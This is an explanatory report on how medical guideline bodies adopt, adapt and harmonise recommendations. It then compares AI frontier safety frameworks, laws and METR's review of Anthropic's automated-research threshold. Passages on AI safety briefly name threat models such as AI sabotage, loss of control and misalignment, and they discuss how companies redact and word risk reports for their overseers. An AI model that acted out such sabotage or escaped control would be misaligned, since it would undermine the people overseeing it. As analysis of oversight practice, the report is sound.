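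### Adopting, adapting or writing anew

Adaptation usually begins with a finished guideline from elsewhere. An older method, ADAPTE, has 24 steps in three phases, according to *Development, Evaluation, and impLemenTation for guideline adaptation*. The GRADE group later proposed GRADE-ADOLOPMENT, a procedure that begins with the local panel's own questions. Its name blends "adoption", "adaptation" and "development". Schünemann, Wiercioch and colleagues tested it in Saudi Arabia, as *GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks* (2017) explains. WHO's *Strengthening countries' capacities to adopt and adapt evidence-based guidelines* (2023) divides the procedure into 15 steps, which can be reduced to six.

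1. Choose a topic, find out which guidelines already cover it, and appoint a panel from several professions.
2. Rank the questions. In the Saudi programme, panel members scored each one from 1 to 9 for its importance in their country.
3. Find source guidelines that are relevant, recent and preferably based on GRADE. They should score above 60 percent on the AGREE II checklist for both rigour and editorial independence.
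4. Match each question to a recommendation in a source guideline. If there is no match, the panel will have to write its own.
5. Fill in an "evidence to decision" table for each question. It has a row for each thing that should affect the advice: the size of the problem, what patients value, the certainty of the evidence, the balance of benefit and harm, cost, fairness, acceptability and feasibility. If the source panel published such a table, the new panel goes through its judgments one by one. Staff update the evidence review where necessary and add local data.
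6. Decide on the direction and strength of the advice, then compare it with the source. If the two match, the panel has adopted the recommendation. If they differ, it has adapted it.

WHO includes local data in step 5 because a treatment's relative effect is often much the same everywhere, while costs, preferences and feasibility vary. The starting risk also varies. The Canadian task force had weakly recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties, but the Saudi panel conditionally recommended them because it presumed that younger Saudi women had a higher risk of breast cancer. The panel's reasoning is sound if they do, but a country with a young population will have many young patients even if a woman of 45 there is at no greater risk than a Canadian woman of the same age. Because the panel gave its reason, anyone with good Saudi cancer statistics can check it.

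The Saudi programme produced 226 recommendations in 22 guidelines over two rounds, which took about four and six months of working time. Major guideline bodies can take up to three years to produce a single guideline. The programme adopted few of the 226 unchanged, partly because the source panels had published too little about their judgments for anyone to agree or disagree with them.

The programme also had help that many countries lack, from methodologists at McMaster University in Canada who led the technical work. *The development of the GIN‐McMaster checklist extension for guideline adaptation protocol* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that published adapted guidelines are generally of low quality and do not follow any of the established methods. *Using the GRADE‐ADOLOPMENT framework in developing the Philippine national screening guideline recommendations* reports that the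 procedure was workable with scarce resources, though this is a self-assessment.

### How Hypertension Canada chose between three guidelines

Hypertension Canada, a nonprofit that issues the country's main blood pressure guidelines, published a guideline for primary care in May 2025. *Hypertension Canada guideline for the diagnosis and treatment of hypertension in adults* (Goupil, Tsuyuki and colleagues, 2025) explains that the committee combined ADAPTE, a process for adapting existing guidelines, with GRADE ratings. The committee assessed international guidelines from the previous ten years on the quality of their evidence reviews, how explicitly they rated the evidence, how clear they were and how recent. It chose the European Society of Cardiology's from 2024, the World Health Organization's from 2021 and the ACC/AHA's from 2017, and relied on their evidence reviews instead of commissioning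 its own.

The committee met monthly from July 2024 to January 2025. When members could not all agree, they voted, and a recommendation needed more than 70 percent of the vote to pass. In an appendix, Hypertension Canada gave the three bodies' wording for each recommendation and explained its own choice.

| | ESC (2024) | ACC/AHA (2017) | WHO (2021) | Hypertension Canada (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
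| Hypertension begins at | 140/90 | 130/80 | No recommendation | 130/80 |
| Drugs for everyone from | 140/90 | 140/90 | 140/90 | 140/90 |
| Drugs for people at high risk from | 130/80, after 3 months of lifestyle changes | 130/80 | 130 systolic | 130 systolic |
| Target for people at high risk | 120 to 129 systolic | Below 130/80 | Below 130 systolic | Below 130 systolic |
| Target for others | 120 to 129 systolic | Below 130/80 (conditional) | Below 140/90 | Below 130 systolic |

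The drug thresholds were easy to reconcile because the three bodies nearly agreed on them. For the definition of hypertension, the committee first rejected the intermediate category of "elevated" pressure, which both the ESC and the ACC/AHA use, as a "gray zone" that would confuse primary care. It then chose 130/80 over 140/90, partly because of the evidence on risk and partly to make the definition match the target.

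The target was a harder choice. The committee chose 130 instead of 120 partly because clinic readings differ from trial readings and most participants in large trials with a target of 120 never reached it. Unlike WHO, it did not set a looser target for people without other illnesses, because clinicians at a national congress in 2023 had asked for something simpler. Simplicity is a reasonable goal, but the clinicians' request isn't evidence about low-risk patients.

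The simplification also affected the rating. The committee adopted the ESC's "strong, high certainty" rating for everyone with hypertension, although for people at lower risk the ACC/AHA had made only a conditional recommendation and WHO had set a target of 140/90. A family doctor who does not read the appendix would not know that two of the three source panels had been more cautious. The practical effect is smaller than the rating suggests. The committee advises against starting drugs in low-risk people whose systolic pressure is in the 130s, so the rating matters mostly for those already on treatment.

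The committee's rules on conflicts of interest were fairly strict. Both chairs had to be free of relevant financial interests, and two members with links to drug companies could discuss the drug recommendations but not vote on them. However, Goupil and colleagues describe the committee as mostly primary care providers, while their own list shows that six of the twelve members, including both chairs, are hypertension specialists. Hypertension Canada also gets 63 percent of its income from endorsing blood pressure devices, and its first recommendation is to use a validated device. The ESC gives the same advice, so the income probably didn't affect the recommendation.

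An adapted guideline can also fall behind its sources. Later in 2025, the ACC/AHA replaced the guideline the Canadians had used. The new version recommends a drug for low-risk people who stay at 130/80 or above after three to six months of lifestyle changes, while the Canadian committee advises rechecking them every six to twelve months. Hypertension Canada promises an update when relevant new data emerge or cheaper combination pills reach the Canadian market, but its promise does not cover changes to a source guideline.

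### Harmonising several societies' guidelines: C-CHANGE

Many patients have several conditions, and each condition may have its own medical society. A Canadian with diabetes, high cholesterol and high blood pressure is covered by at least three national guidelines. The Canadian Cardiovascular Harmonized National Guidelines Endeavour (C-CHANGE) brings together the societies responsible for these and related subjects, such as stroke, smoking and obesity. Their representatives select the recommendations that matter most in primary care, remove inconsistencies and publish a single set. The first set appeared in 2011, with updates in 2014, 2018 and 2022.

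Each society keeps its own panel and full guideline, so C-CHANGE requires less of them than a joint panel would. But the combined set can become outdated when a society revises its guideline between editions. When Hypertension Canada lowered its blood pressure threshold for hypertension and its treatment target in 2025, its advice no longer matched the 2022 set.

It is hard to tell how much C-CHANGE has helped patients. Goupil and colleagues report that hypertension treatment and control in Canada, once among the best in the world, have declined in recent years. The decline may have other causes, and control might have been worse without C-CHANGE, but harmonised advice was not enough to prevent it.

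### How the US national committee ended

In 2013, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute handed responsibility for blood pressure guidelines to the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, a change Lin calls abrupt. The institute said it would keep sponsoring evidence reviews and leave writing recommendations to outside organisations. Separating the two jobs is defensible and resembles the shared reviews described above, but the institute did it when the eighth Joint National Committee had already reviewed the evidence and was turning it into recommendations.

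The committee's members did not want the cardiology societies' boards to control their text, so they published it themselves in a medical journal. They raised the blood pressure at which most people aged 60 or over should start treatment from 140/90 to 150/90. Five of the 17 members published a dissent, arguing for keeping 140 for most people under 80.

The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) and other primary care groups then declined to join the cardiology societies' new panel. According to Lin, they objected to conflicts of interest and departures from the Institute of Medicine's standards for trustworthy guidelines. Lin helped write the AAFP's later guideline, so this account comes from one side of the dispute. Still, the sequence of events explains the breakdown well. No single society had controlled the process under the institute. Once two specialist societies ran it, the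 generalists had to either join a panel they did not control or stay out, and staying out was easy because a rival guideline already existed. In 2017 the two sides issued their conflicting targets.

### How the European societies separated

The European Society of Hypertension (ESH) and the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) published their first joint guideline in 2003 and revised it together in 2007, 2013 and 2018. They then decided to stop working together, according to *European Hypertension Guidelines* (2026), a review from the University of Athens. The review gives no reason for the decision. The ESH published its own guideline in 2023, and the ESC published its own in 2024.

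A dispute over the evidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two guidelines agree on much. Both define hypertension the same way, use the same risk calculators, start most patients on two drugs and aim for similar pressures in most of them, though their default targets differ. Institutional reasons may have mattered as much. Each society has its own board, congress and journal, and a joint text needs the approval of both boards. This is an inference, and less certain than the account of the American case.

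Separation has produced some real conflicts beyond the target:

- The ESC suggests a blood test for every adult with confirmed hypertension to look for primary aldosteronism, in which the adrenal glands make too much of a hormone that raises blood pressure. The ESH advises the test only when something about the patient raises suspicion.
- The ESH counts beta blockers among the first-choice drugs. The ESC keeps them for patients with another reason to take them, such as angina, because they prevent fewer strokes.
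- If two low-dose drugs are not enough, the ESH advises raising the doses before adding a third drug, and the ESC advises the reverse.

### Is one agreed guideline better?

The usual argument for a single guideline is that conflicting ones confuse doctors, who then treat patients less well. Goupil and colleagues mention differing targets as one proposed cause of Canada's decline in blood pressure control, along with overly complicated recommendations, poor implementation and too little involvement of front-line clinicians, but nobody has separated the effects of the four.

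The evidence that a uniform protocol helps is stronger. Goupil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of randomised trials in which standard treatment protocols lowered systolic pressure by 6.7 points more than usual care did. At Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, the share of patients with controlled blood pressure rose from 44 to 90 percent in just over a decade under a programme built on such protocols. But a clinic or health system can adopt one protocol without waiting for the societies to agree, as Kaiser did. These results therefore support local protocols more than a single national guideline.

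Agreement also saves money, since two panels that review the same trials duplicate months of work. But a mistake in a shared review reaches every guideline that uses it. The Canadian committee and the ACC/AHA's 2025 panel, for example, took their estimate of how often intensive treatment causes low blood pressure from the same meta-analysis, which found a much lower rate than SPRINT did. If the meta-analysis undercounts, both guidelines understate the harm, and a doctor can't detect the error by comparing them.

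Another objection is that a panel that must produce one text may settle on a vague statement, or on a confident one that hides a disagreement, as with the Canadian target for low-risk patients. The society that runs the process also tends to choose the members and the questions. The American family doctors objected to this kind of control, and most people with hypertension are treated in primary care.

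There is some evidence that separate panels catch each other's omissions. The UK's NICE had made no recommendation on whether to open all the narrowed arteries or only the blocked one in certain heart attack patients, because it had only two trials with about 200 participants in total. The Saudi panel repeated the search and found two more trials, which brought the total to about 1,000 participants. It conditionally recommended opening all the narrowed arteries. Darzi's panel had less confidence in some evidence than the American panel did. In both cases, the second panel checked the first panel's review, which takes far less work than doing a new one.

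The American blood pressure dispute is a more mixed example. In 2017 the ACP and the AAFP repeated the eighth committee's looser threshold for older people, so two separate bodies copied a judgment instead of testing it. The cardiology societies' rival guideline at least gave doctors an alternative. The AAFP tightened its target in 2022, which implies that its earlier advice had left some older patients undertreated. But its panel changed course because of a new Cochrane review, and Lin does not credit the rival guideline.

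On this evidence, guideline bodies should share reviews more often and be slower to insist on a single text. Sharing works best when the second body reruns the search and rates the evidence again, as the Saudi and Middle Eastern panels did. A single text makes most sense where the bodies already agree on the values at stake and differ only by accident, as with two unvalidated cutoffs for asthma control.

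### What bodies can do without agreeing

Guideline bodies that can't agree can still tell readers where they differ. The simplest way is to publish their evidence-to-decision tables, as *GRADE Guidance 39* (Akl, Darzi and colleagues), an update of the adaptation procedure, urges panels to do. Hypertension Canada's appendix is a good model because it identifies the rival recommendation and gives the reason for departing from it. Panels can also publish dissents. The five dissenting members of the eighth committee published theirs, which showed readers that the new threshold was a close call. The USPSTF's rules do not allow published dissents.

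It would help more if each body also named the finding that would change its advice. For example, the ACC/AHA recommends a drug for low-risk adults with a systolic pressure in the 130s if lifestyle changes fail, and Hypertension Canada does not. No large trial has tested this treatment in such people, so the two bodies differ over whether to assume that the relative benefit seen at high risk also applies to them and, if so, whether the small absolute gain is worth a daily pill. A joint statement could explain this disagreement in a paragraph and describe the trial that would show whether the relative benefit is the same.

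The question is still open because that trial would have to be very large. Suppose the ten-year risk is 3 percent and treatment cuts it by a quarter, as it did in SPRINT. For the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, researchers would need about 380 heart attacks, strokes and similar events, which means following roughly 29,000 people for five years. SPRINT enrolled 9,361. If nobody is likely to pay for such a trial, the two bodies should say that their advice rests on an assumption and probably will continue to.

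Trials cannot resolve some disagreements, such as the one between the ACP and the USPSTF over how many false alarms are acceptable for each death averted. Each panel could publish the number it would accept, and a woman could compare it with her own.

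## Where AI safety guidance diverges

Several guideline bodies also advise developers of the most capable AI models, but they disagree about when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards and what the developer should then do. Medical panels write guidelines for doctors who had no part in drafting them, whereas the most detailed AI guidance comes from the developers themselves, and a company usually decides whether its own rules have started to apply.

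A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its most capable models and for what it will do when they reach set levels of danger, called capability thresholds. A capability threshold works like the blood pressure at which a doctor should start a drug, except that nobody has trials to show where to set it.

### Who advises developers, and with what force

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with one, more than double the number at the start of the year. The total has probably grown since, because California now requires the largest developers to publish one.

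| Guideline body | Main guidance | Force at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Their own frontier safety frameworks | Voluntary, but California can fine a large developer for breaking its own |
| Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers | Technical reports on testing and safeguards | Voluntary |
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | AI Risk Management Framework (2023) and a supplement on generative AI (2024) | Voluntary |
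| International standards bodies ISO and IEC | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), on managing AI within an organisation | Voluntary; auditors can certify a company, and customers can demand the certificate |
| European Union | Code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | Voluntary way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act |
| UK AI Security Institute | Research and guidance on testing models and their safeguards | Voluntary; it tests models that companies agree to share |
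| California | SB 53 | Law since January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Law, due to take effect in January 2027 |

NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known as the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Like its British counterpart, it tests models by agreement with AI companies and cannot block a release.

Signing the EU code is optional, but the AI Act duties behind it are mandatory. Meta declined to sign in 2025 and still has to satisfy the act in some other way. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, by up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

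California's law, by contrast, requires a large developer to publish a framework and keep to it, but does not specify which safeguards to adopt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a violation can cost up to $1 million, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The law gives companies a reason to promise little, since a vague promise is hard to break. A company can also change its framework at any time if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

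These bodies are less independent of one another than the list suggests. METR, a US nonprofit that tests advanced models, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with the UK institute, belongs to NIST's consortium on AI safety and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. Murray helped score the companies' frameworks for Stelling's study and also helped write the Bengio report. The field is small, so such overlap is hard to avoid, but agreement among several documents may come from a few of the same people.

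### Five practices side by side

The table compares three company frameworks with the two sets of rules that have legal consequences. It uses OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025. Companies revise these texts often (Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026), so a developer should check for a later version before relying on any entry.

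| Practice | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU code | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated research; loss of control | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; loss of control | Weapons, crimes by AI systems and loss of control that could kill or injure over 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage |
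| Threshold for weapons safeguards | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Meaningful help to novices with basic technical training | Help to poorly or moderately resourced groups that adds severe harm | The company sets its own | The company sets its own |
| Outside tests before release | Not required; outsiders must review some risk reports | At the company's discretion | At the company's discretion | Expected, with exceptions | Not required; the company must disclose any it used |
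| What the company publishes | A risk report every 3 to 6 months, with redactions | Test results with major releases | Test results with major releases | Summaries where needed; full reports go to the AI Office | Its framework, and a report with each new model |
| May it relax if competitors do? | Keeps a fixed minimum; stricter steps depend on competitors | Yes, on conditions | Its adoption of the measures may depend on others | No such provision | No rule, but it must justify any change |

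The three company frameworks are most similar on weapons. All of them add requirements when a model could help non-experts cause mass harm. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

Both sets of legal rules let each company choose its own thresholds. A regulator in Brussels or Sacramento can ask whether a developer acted on its threshold, but the rules set no common number when two companies have chosen different ones.

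### Differences that are not conflicts

Many of the differences in the table are not real conflicts, because a developer can follow all the documents at once. The largest group concerns scope. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, but OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's do. A developer can follow all three by including cyberattacks in its tests, much as a doctor treating pouchitis follows the only guideline that mentions it.

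The laws also cover different models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, while California's law starts at 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations comes under the EU rules but not California's.

Lists of security threats differ in the same way. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025) compares the catalogues of attacks on AI systems published by NIST, the research organisation MITRE and the security group OWASP. According to the report, MITRE's and OWASP's catalogues leave out harmful content, and all three are incomplete on software supply chain attacks. The report rates Cisco's own framework complete on all seven points compared. Cisco sells AI security products, so this self-assessment deserves little weight, but the finding that the other catalogues overlap only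 in part is plausible, since NIST describes its list as not exhaustive.

Guidelines also differ in detail. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 describe how an organisation should manage risk, including who is responsible, how staff record decisions and how often managers review them. Neither specifies a level of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, so an auditor can certify a company's management under ISO/IEC 42001 without assessing its models. A developer can follow both these documents and a frontier safety framework, but the certificate is not evidence that the framework's thresholds are sensible.

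Some recommendations differ only in legal force. The EU code expects independent outside evaluators to test a model unless the developer can show that it is about as safe as one already assessed, or cannot find anyone qualified. The company frameworks make such testing optional, so a company that brings in outside evaluators complies with everything in the table.

### Two real conflicts

One conflict concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. The fear is that such systems could make models more capable faster than anyone can test them. The companies have chosen different measures of this and different cutoffs:

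- Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace at which AI improves, if automation plausibly accounts for much of it.
- OpenAI has two levels. Its "High" level is a model that helps each researcher as much as a capable research engineer as an assistant would. Its "Critical" level is, among other things, a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.
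- Google DeepMind refers to a substantial acceleration over historical rates and does not give a number.

Under Anthropic's policy, a laboratory should be logging all its critical development work and carrying out ambitious security projects once AI has doubled its pace. Under OpenAI's framework, the same laboratory has probably passed the High threshold, which calls for strong security, but is well short of Critical. At five times the old pace, OpenAI's framework would require it to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, while Anthropic's policy would in most circumstances let it continue. As with the asthma guidelines, each cutoff is a reasonable guess that nobody has validated.

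The other conflict is about what a company should do when a rival doesn't take precautions. Stelling and colleagues measured frameworks against an ideal in which a company that cannot meet its own safety requirements pauses development or deployment until it can. Anthropic used to promise something close to this. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company dropped the promise in February 2026, partly because an executive saw no sense in one company committing itself while competitors raced ahead.

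Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now lists what the company plans to do itself and what it recommends to the whole industry in separate columns. It says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that the risk to society depends on all developers together, and that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

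The argument has some force, but it depends on a claim about what rivals would do, and every company can make the same claim about the others. Stelling and colleagues found that several of the twelve companies measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards collectively over time. OpenAI tries to limit the problem by setting conditions. It may lower a safeguard if a rival has released a high-risk system without a comparable one, but it must confirm that this has happened, publicly announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. If all companies followed the last condition, standards could still fall, but each company would have to keep stronger protections than the rival it was reacting to.

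Anthropic keeps a minimum set of safeguards whatever its competitors do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists these as filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who gets access, and security measures. The policy also obliges Anthropic to delay a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one as capable, or strong evidence that all competitors who will soon have one can show they have contained the risk of catastrophe. In the second case, Anthropic must at least match them.

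Both conditions require good evidence about other companies' secret work, which Anthropic concedes it will often lack. The policy's default therefore matters as much as it does for a patient with no strong view. When Anthropic doesn't know where its rivals stand, neither obligation applies, and it may go ahead. But if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must approve the risk report, and Anthropic must explain how it made the comparison.

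### Scoring twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published a study of how much the frameworks commit companies to. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted them, and scored each of the twelve companies on every one. For each score they gave a quotation from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

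The criteria fall into four groups: whether the company looks for risks, how it analyses them, what it promises to do about them, and who inside the company makes and checks the decisions. A company's overall score is the weighted average of its scores.

Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. To see how much of the shortfall was avoidable, the researchers built an imaginary framework from the best score any company achieved on each criterion. This "peer ceiling" came to 54 percent. The ceiling can far exceed the best real score because companies are good at different things. If one company scored 60 on one criterion and 0 on another, and a second company did the opposite, each would average 30, but the ceiling would be 60.

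| Group of criteria | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance. The median score for appointing a senior risk officer was zero, although this requires no new science and other industries have done it for decades. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on internal audit. Top scores were lowest for risk analysis, probably because nobody yet knows how to do it well for AI. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept, and most used words such as "severe" that outsiders cannot check.

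Reaching 54 percent, three times the median, is possible on paper, since at least one company was willing to write down each practice. That doesn't show that one company could bear the burden of adopting them all, because some companies that made a strong promise on one point may have managed it only by promising little on others.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses in the scoring: documented commitments may not match what companies do, the scores reflect whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is, and scoring involves judgment. A company that tests carefully but writes a short policy will score below one that writes a long policy and ignores it. Some commitments may also appear in other documents. Anthropic, for instance, covers its compliance with SB 53 in a separate document to keep its main policy short.

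The study also has an intellectual conflict of interest. Its criteria come from a framework that Campos, who co-wrote the study, had published with others earlier in 2025, so the group was measuring companies against its own ideal. Publishing all 780 scores with the reasons for them addresses this well, since anyone who dislikes a criterion can remove it and recalculate.

The scores also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic before it rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause. Some of its commitments are now weaker and others, such as regular risk reports, are new, so the 34 percent no longer describes the policy in force. Stelling and colleagues had already found that companies sometimes weakened commitments without explaining why. California's rule that large developers must justify changes should make that harder.

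### METR and Anthropic: one set of figures, two descriptions

Scoring a company's documents cannot show how a threshold works when the company gets close to it. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic got close to its threshold for automated research.

The policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. Models could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company does not think is close. Or the company could "observe or expect" AI to improve at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI. The second route also requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend seems likely to speed up further if it continues.

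Because progress compounds, doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings three times the computing power and methods three times as efficient, which together are worth 9 times the computing power. A year at double the rate is worth 9 × 9 = 81 times.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said publicly in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

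METR read the private version. In May, METR (2026) had found that the evidence in the same part of Anthropic's previous report, including a small staff survey, did not adequately support its conclusion. This time, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. In Anthropic's example, a year at 1.97 times the old rate would bring a 76-fold increase instead of an 81-fold one.

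"Less than two" was therefore accurate, but, as METR pointed out, "roughly two" would have been more informative. Most of the researchers involved at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July. They disagreed about how to describe a figure close to the threshold to people who could not see the figure.

### METR's own estimate

METR published a second, larger study on the same day, 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on computing power, staffing and test results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic had probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks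 about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Trend in Anthropic's index of test scores | 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same trend under other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same trend with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

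METR suggests that the figure for all developers is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

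If we take that guess literally, AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so on its own it would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That would not have met a threshold that required AI alone to double the pace. Anthropic's threshold is easier to meet because it requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, read the published assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR's review covered the models of July, while Cotra was judging data up to October, so the two do not contradict each other.

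### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

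The reason for the cuts is serious. If the data reveal which methods make AI research faster, publishing them would help every laboratory move faster, including those with weak safeguards. But the data are also valuable trade secrets, and Anthropic's policy lists protecting intellectual property as a separate ground for redaction. An outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed. The cuts were also not routine. Anthropic removed nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although the terms let it veto the entire review.

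METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and which of METR's conclusions depended on it, so readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on METR's word. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all, and suggested that Congress obtain the full version.

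The secrecy also makes the policy itself harder to apply. A company with Anthropic's rules has to judge how soon its competitors will reach the same level to know whether it must delay a model. The redacted evidence is what a competitor would need to make that judgment about Anthropic, and other laboratories have the same reason to hide theirs.

### How the threshold came to be met

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it described the same facts to investors in securities filings. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened once and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

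The day before, Anthropic had written in its published assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed only its safety publications could have missed the change.

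The word "expect" made the determination possible, and there is a good case for including it. By the time test scores show faster progress, the research that produced them is finished, and a company that waits for proof will be setting safeguards for models it has already built. But a forecast is much harder for an outside evaluator to check than a measurement, especially when Anthropic has redacted forecasts for future models. The filing does not name the models Anthropic expects to accelerate progress or specify how much acceleration it expects from them.

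### What the dispute shows about wording

Anthropic has had to reword this threshold several times. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. The April version clarified that it meant the pace of AI progress itself (Anthropic, 2026). The difference is large. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress takes a two- to three-fold speed-up in finding better methods. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four- to nine-fold, and by more as the easy discoveries run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Under the productivity reading, Anthropic would have passed the threshold long before the dispute over the 1.97 figure.

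The July version also settled whether to count a case in which progress would have slowed without AI, but AI's help kept it constant. Research would then be much faster than it would be without AI, though the observed pace would not change. Anthropic decided that this case does not count, because a steady pace gives no reason to expect runaway acceleration. Someone worried about a company's dependence on AI researchers, rather than the speed of progress, would have decided the other way.

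The wording still doesn't specify how sure the company has to be. METR's central figure of 1.9 is below two, but its interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. On that measure, a company that acts on its best estimate or waits until it is confident would not have crossed the line, but one that acts whenever it can't rule out a doubling would have. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used this more cautious rule for biological weapons in 2025. Anthropic's earlier policy also leaned that way for automated research, and in February 2026 the company admitted that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult. If the threshold had specified the burden of proof, as GRADE has panels state their certainty, there would have been less to argue about in August.

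Anthropic must put a heavily redacted risk report through full outside review if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Its November determination concerns expected progress and names no such model. The company's plans for operating beyond the threshold include outside review, but the binding rule depends on a specific model crossing it. It is therefore unclear whether the next report must meet the rule's conditions, which include showing reviewers a nearly complete text and leaving them free to criticise it.

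On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the first filing as a sign that Anthropic would not slow down alone. Unless the company has the evidence about its rivals that the policy calls for, the pause is voluntary and the company can end it at any time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay announcing the pause, also proposes principles for legislation. A pause on general release protects the public from misuse of new models, but it does not by itself slow the acceleration from automated research, which comes from models the company uses internally.

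## How a developer can choose between divergent AI safety practices

When sources disagree, a developer can use much of the method for comparing medical guidelines, with two changes. Legal requirements come first, because some of the documents are binding on the developer. Comparing the consequences of possible mistakes also matters more, because hardly any trials show which safety practices prevent harm.

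### A procedure in five steps

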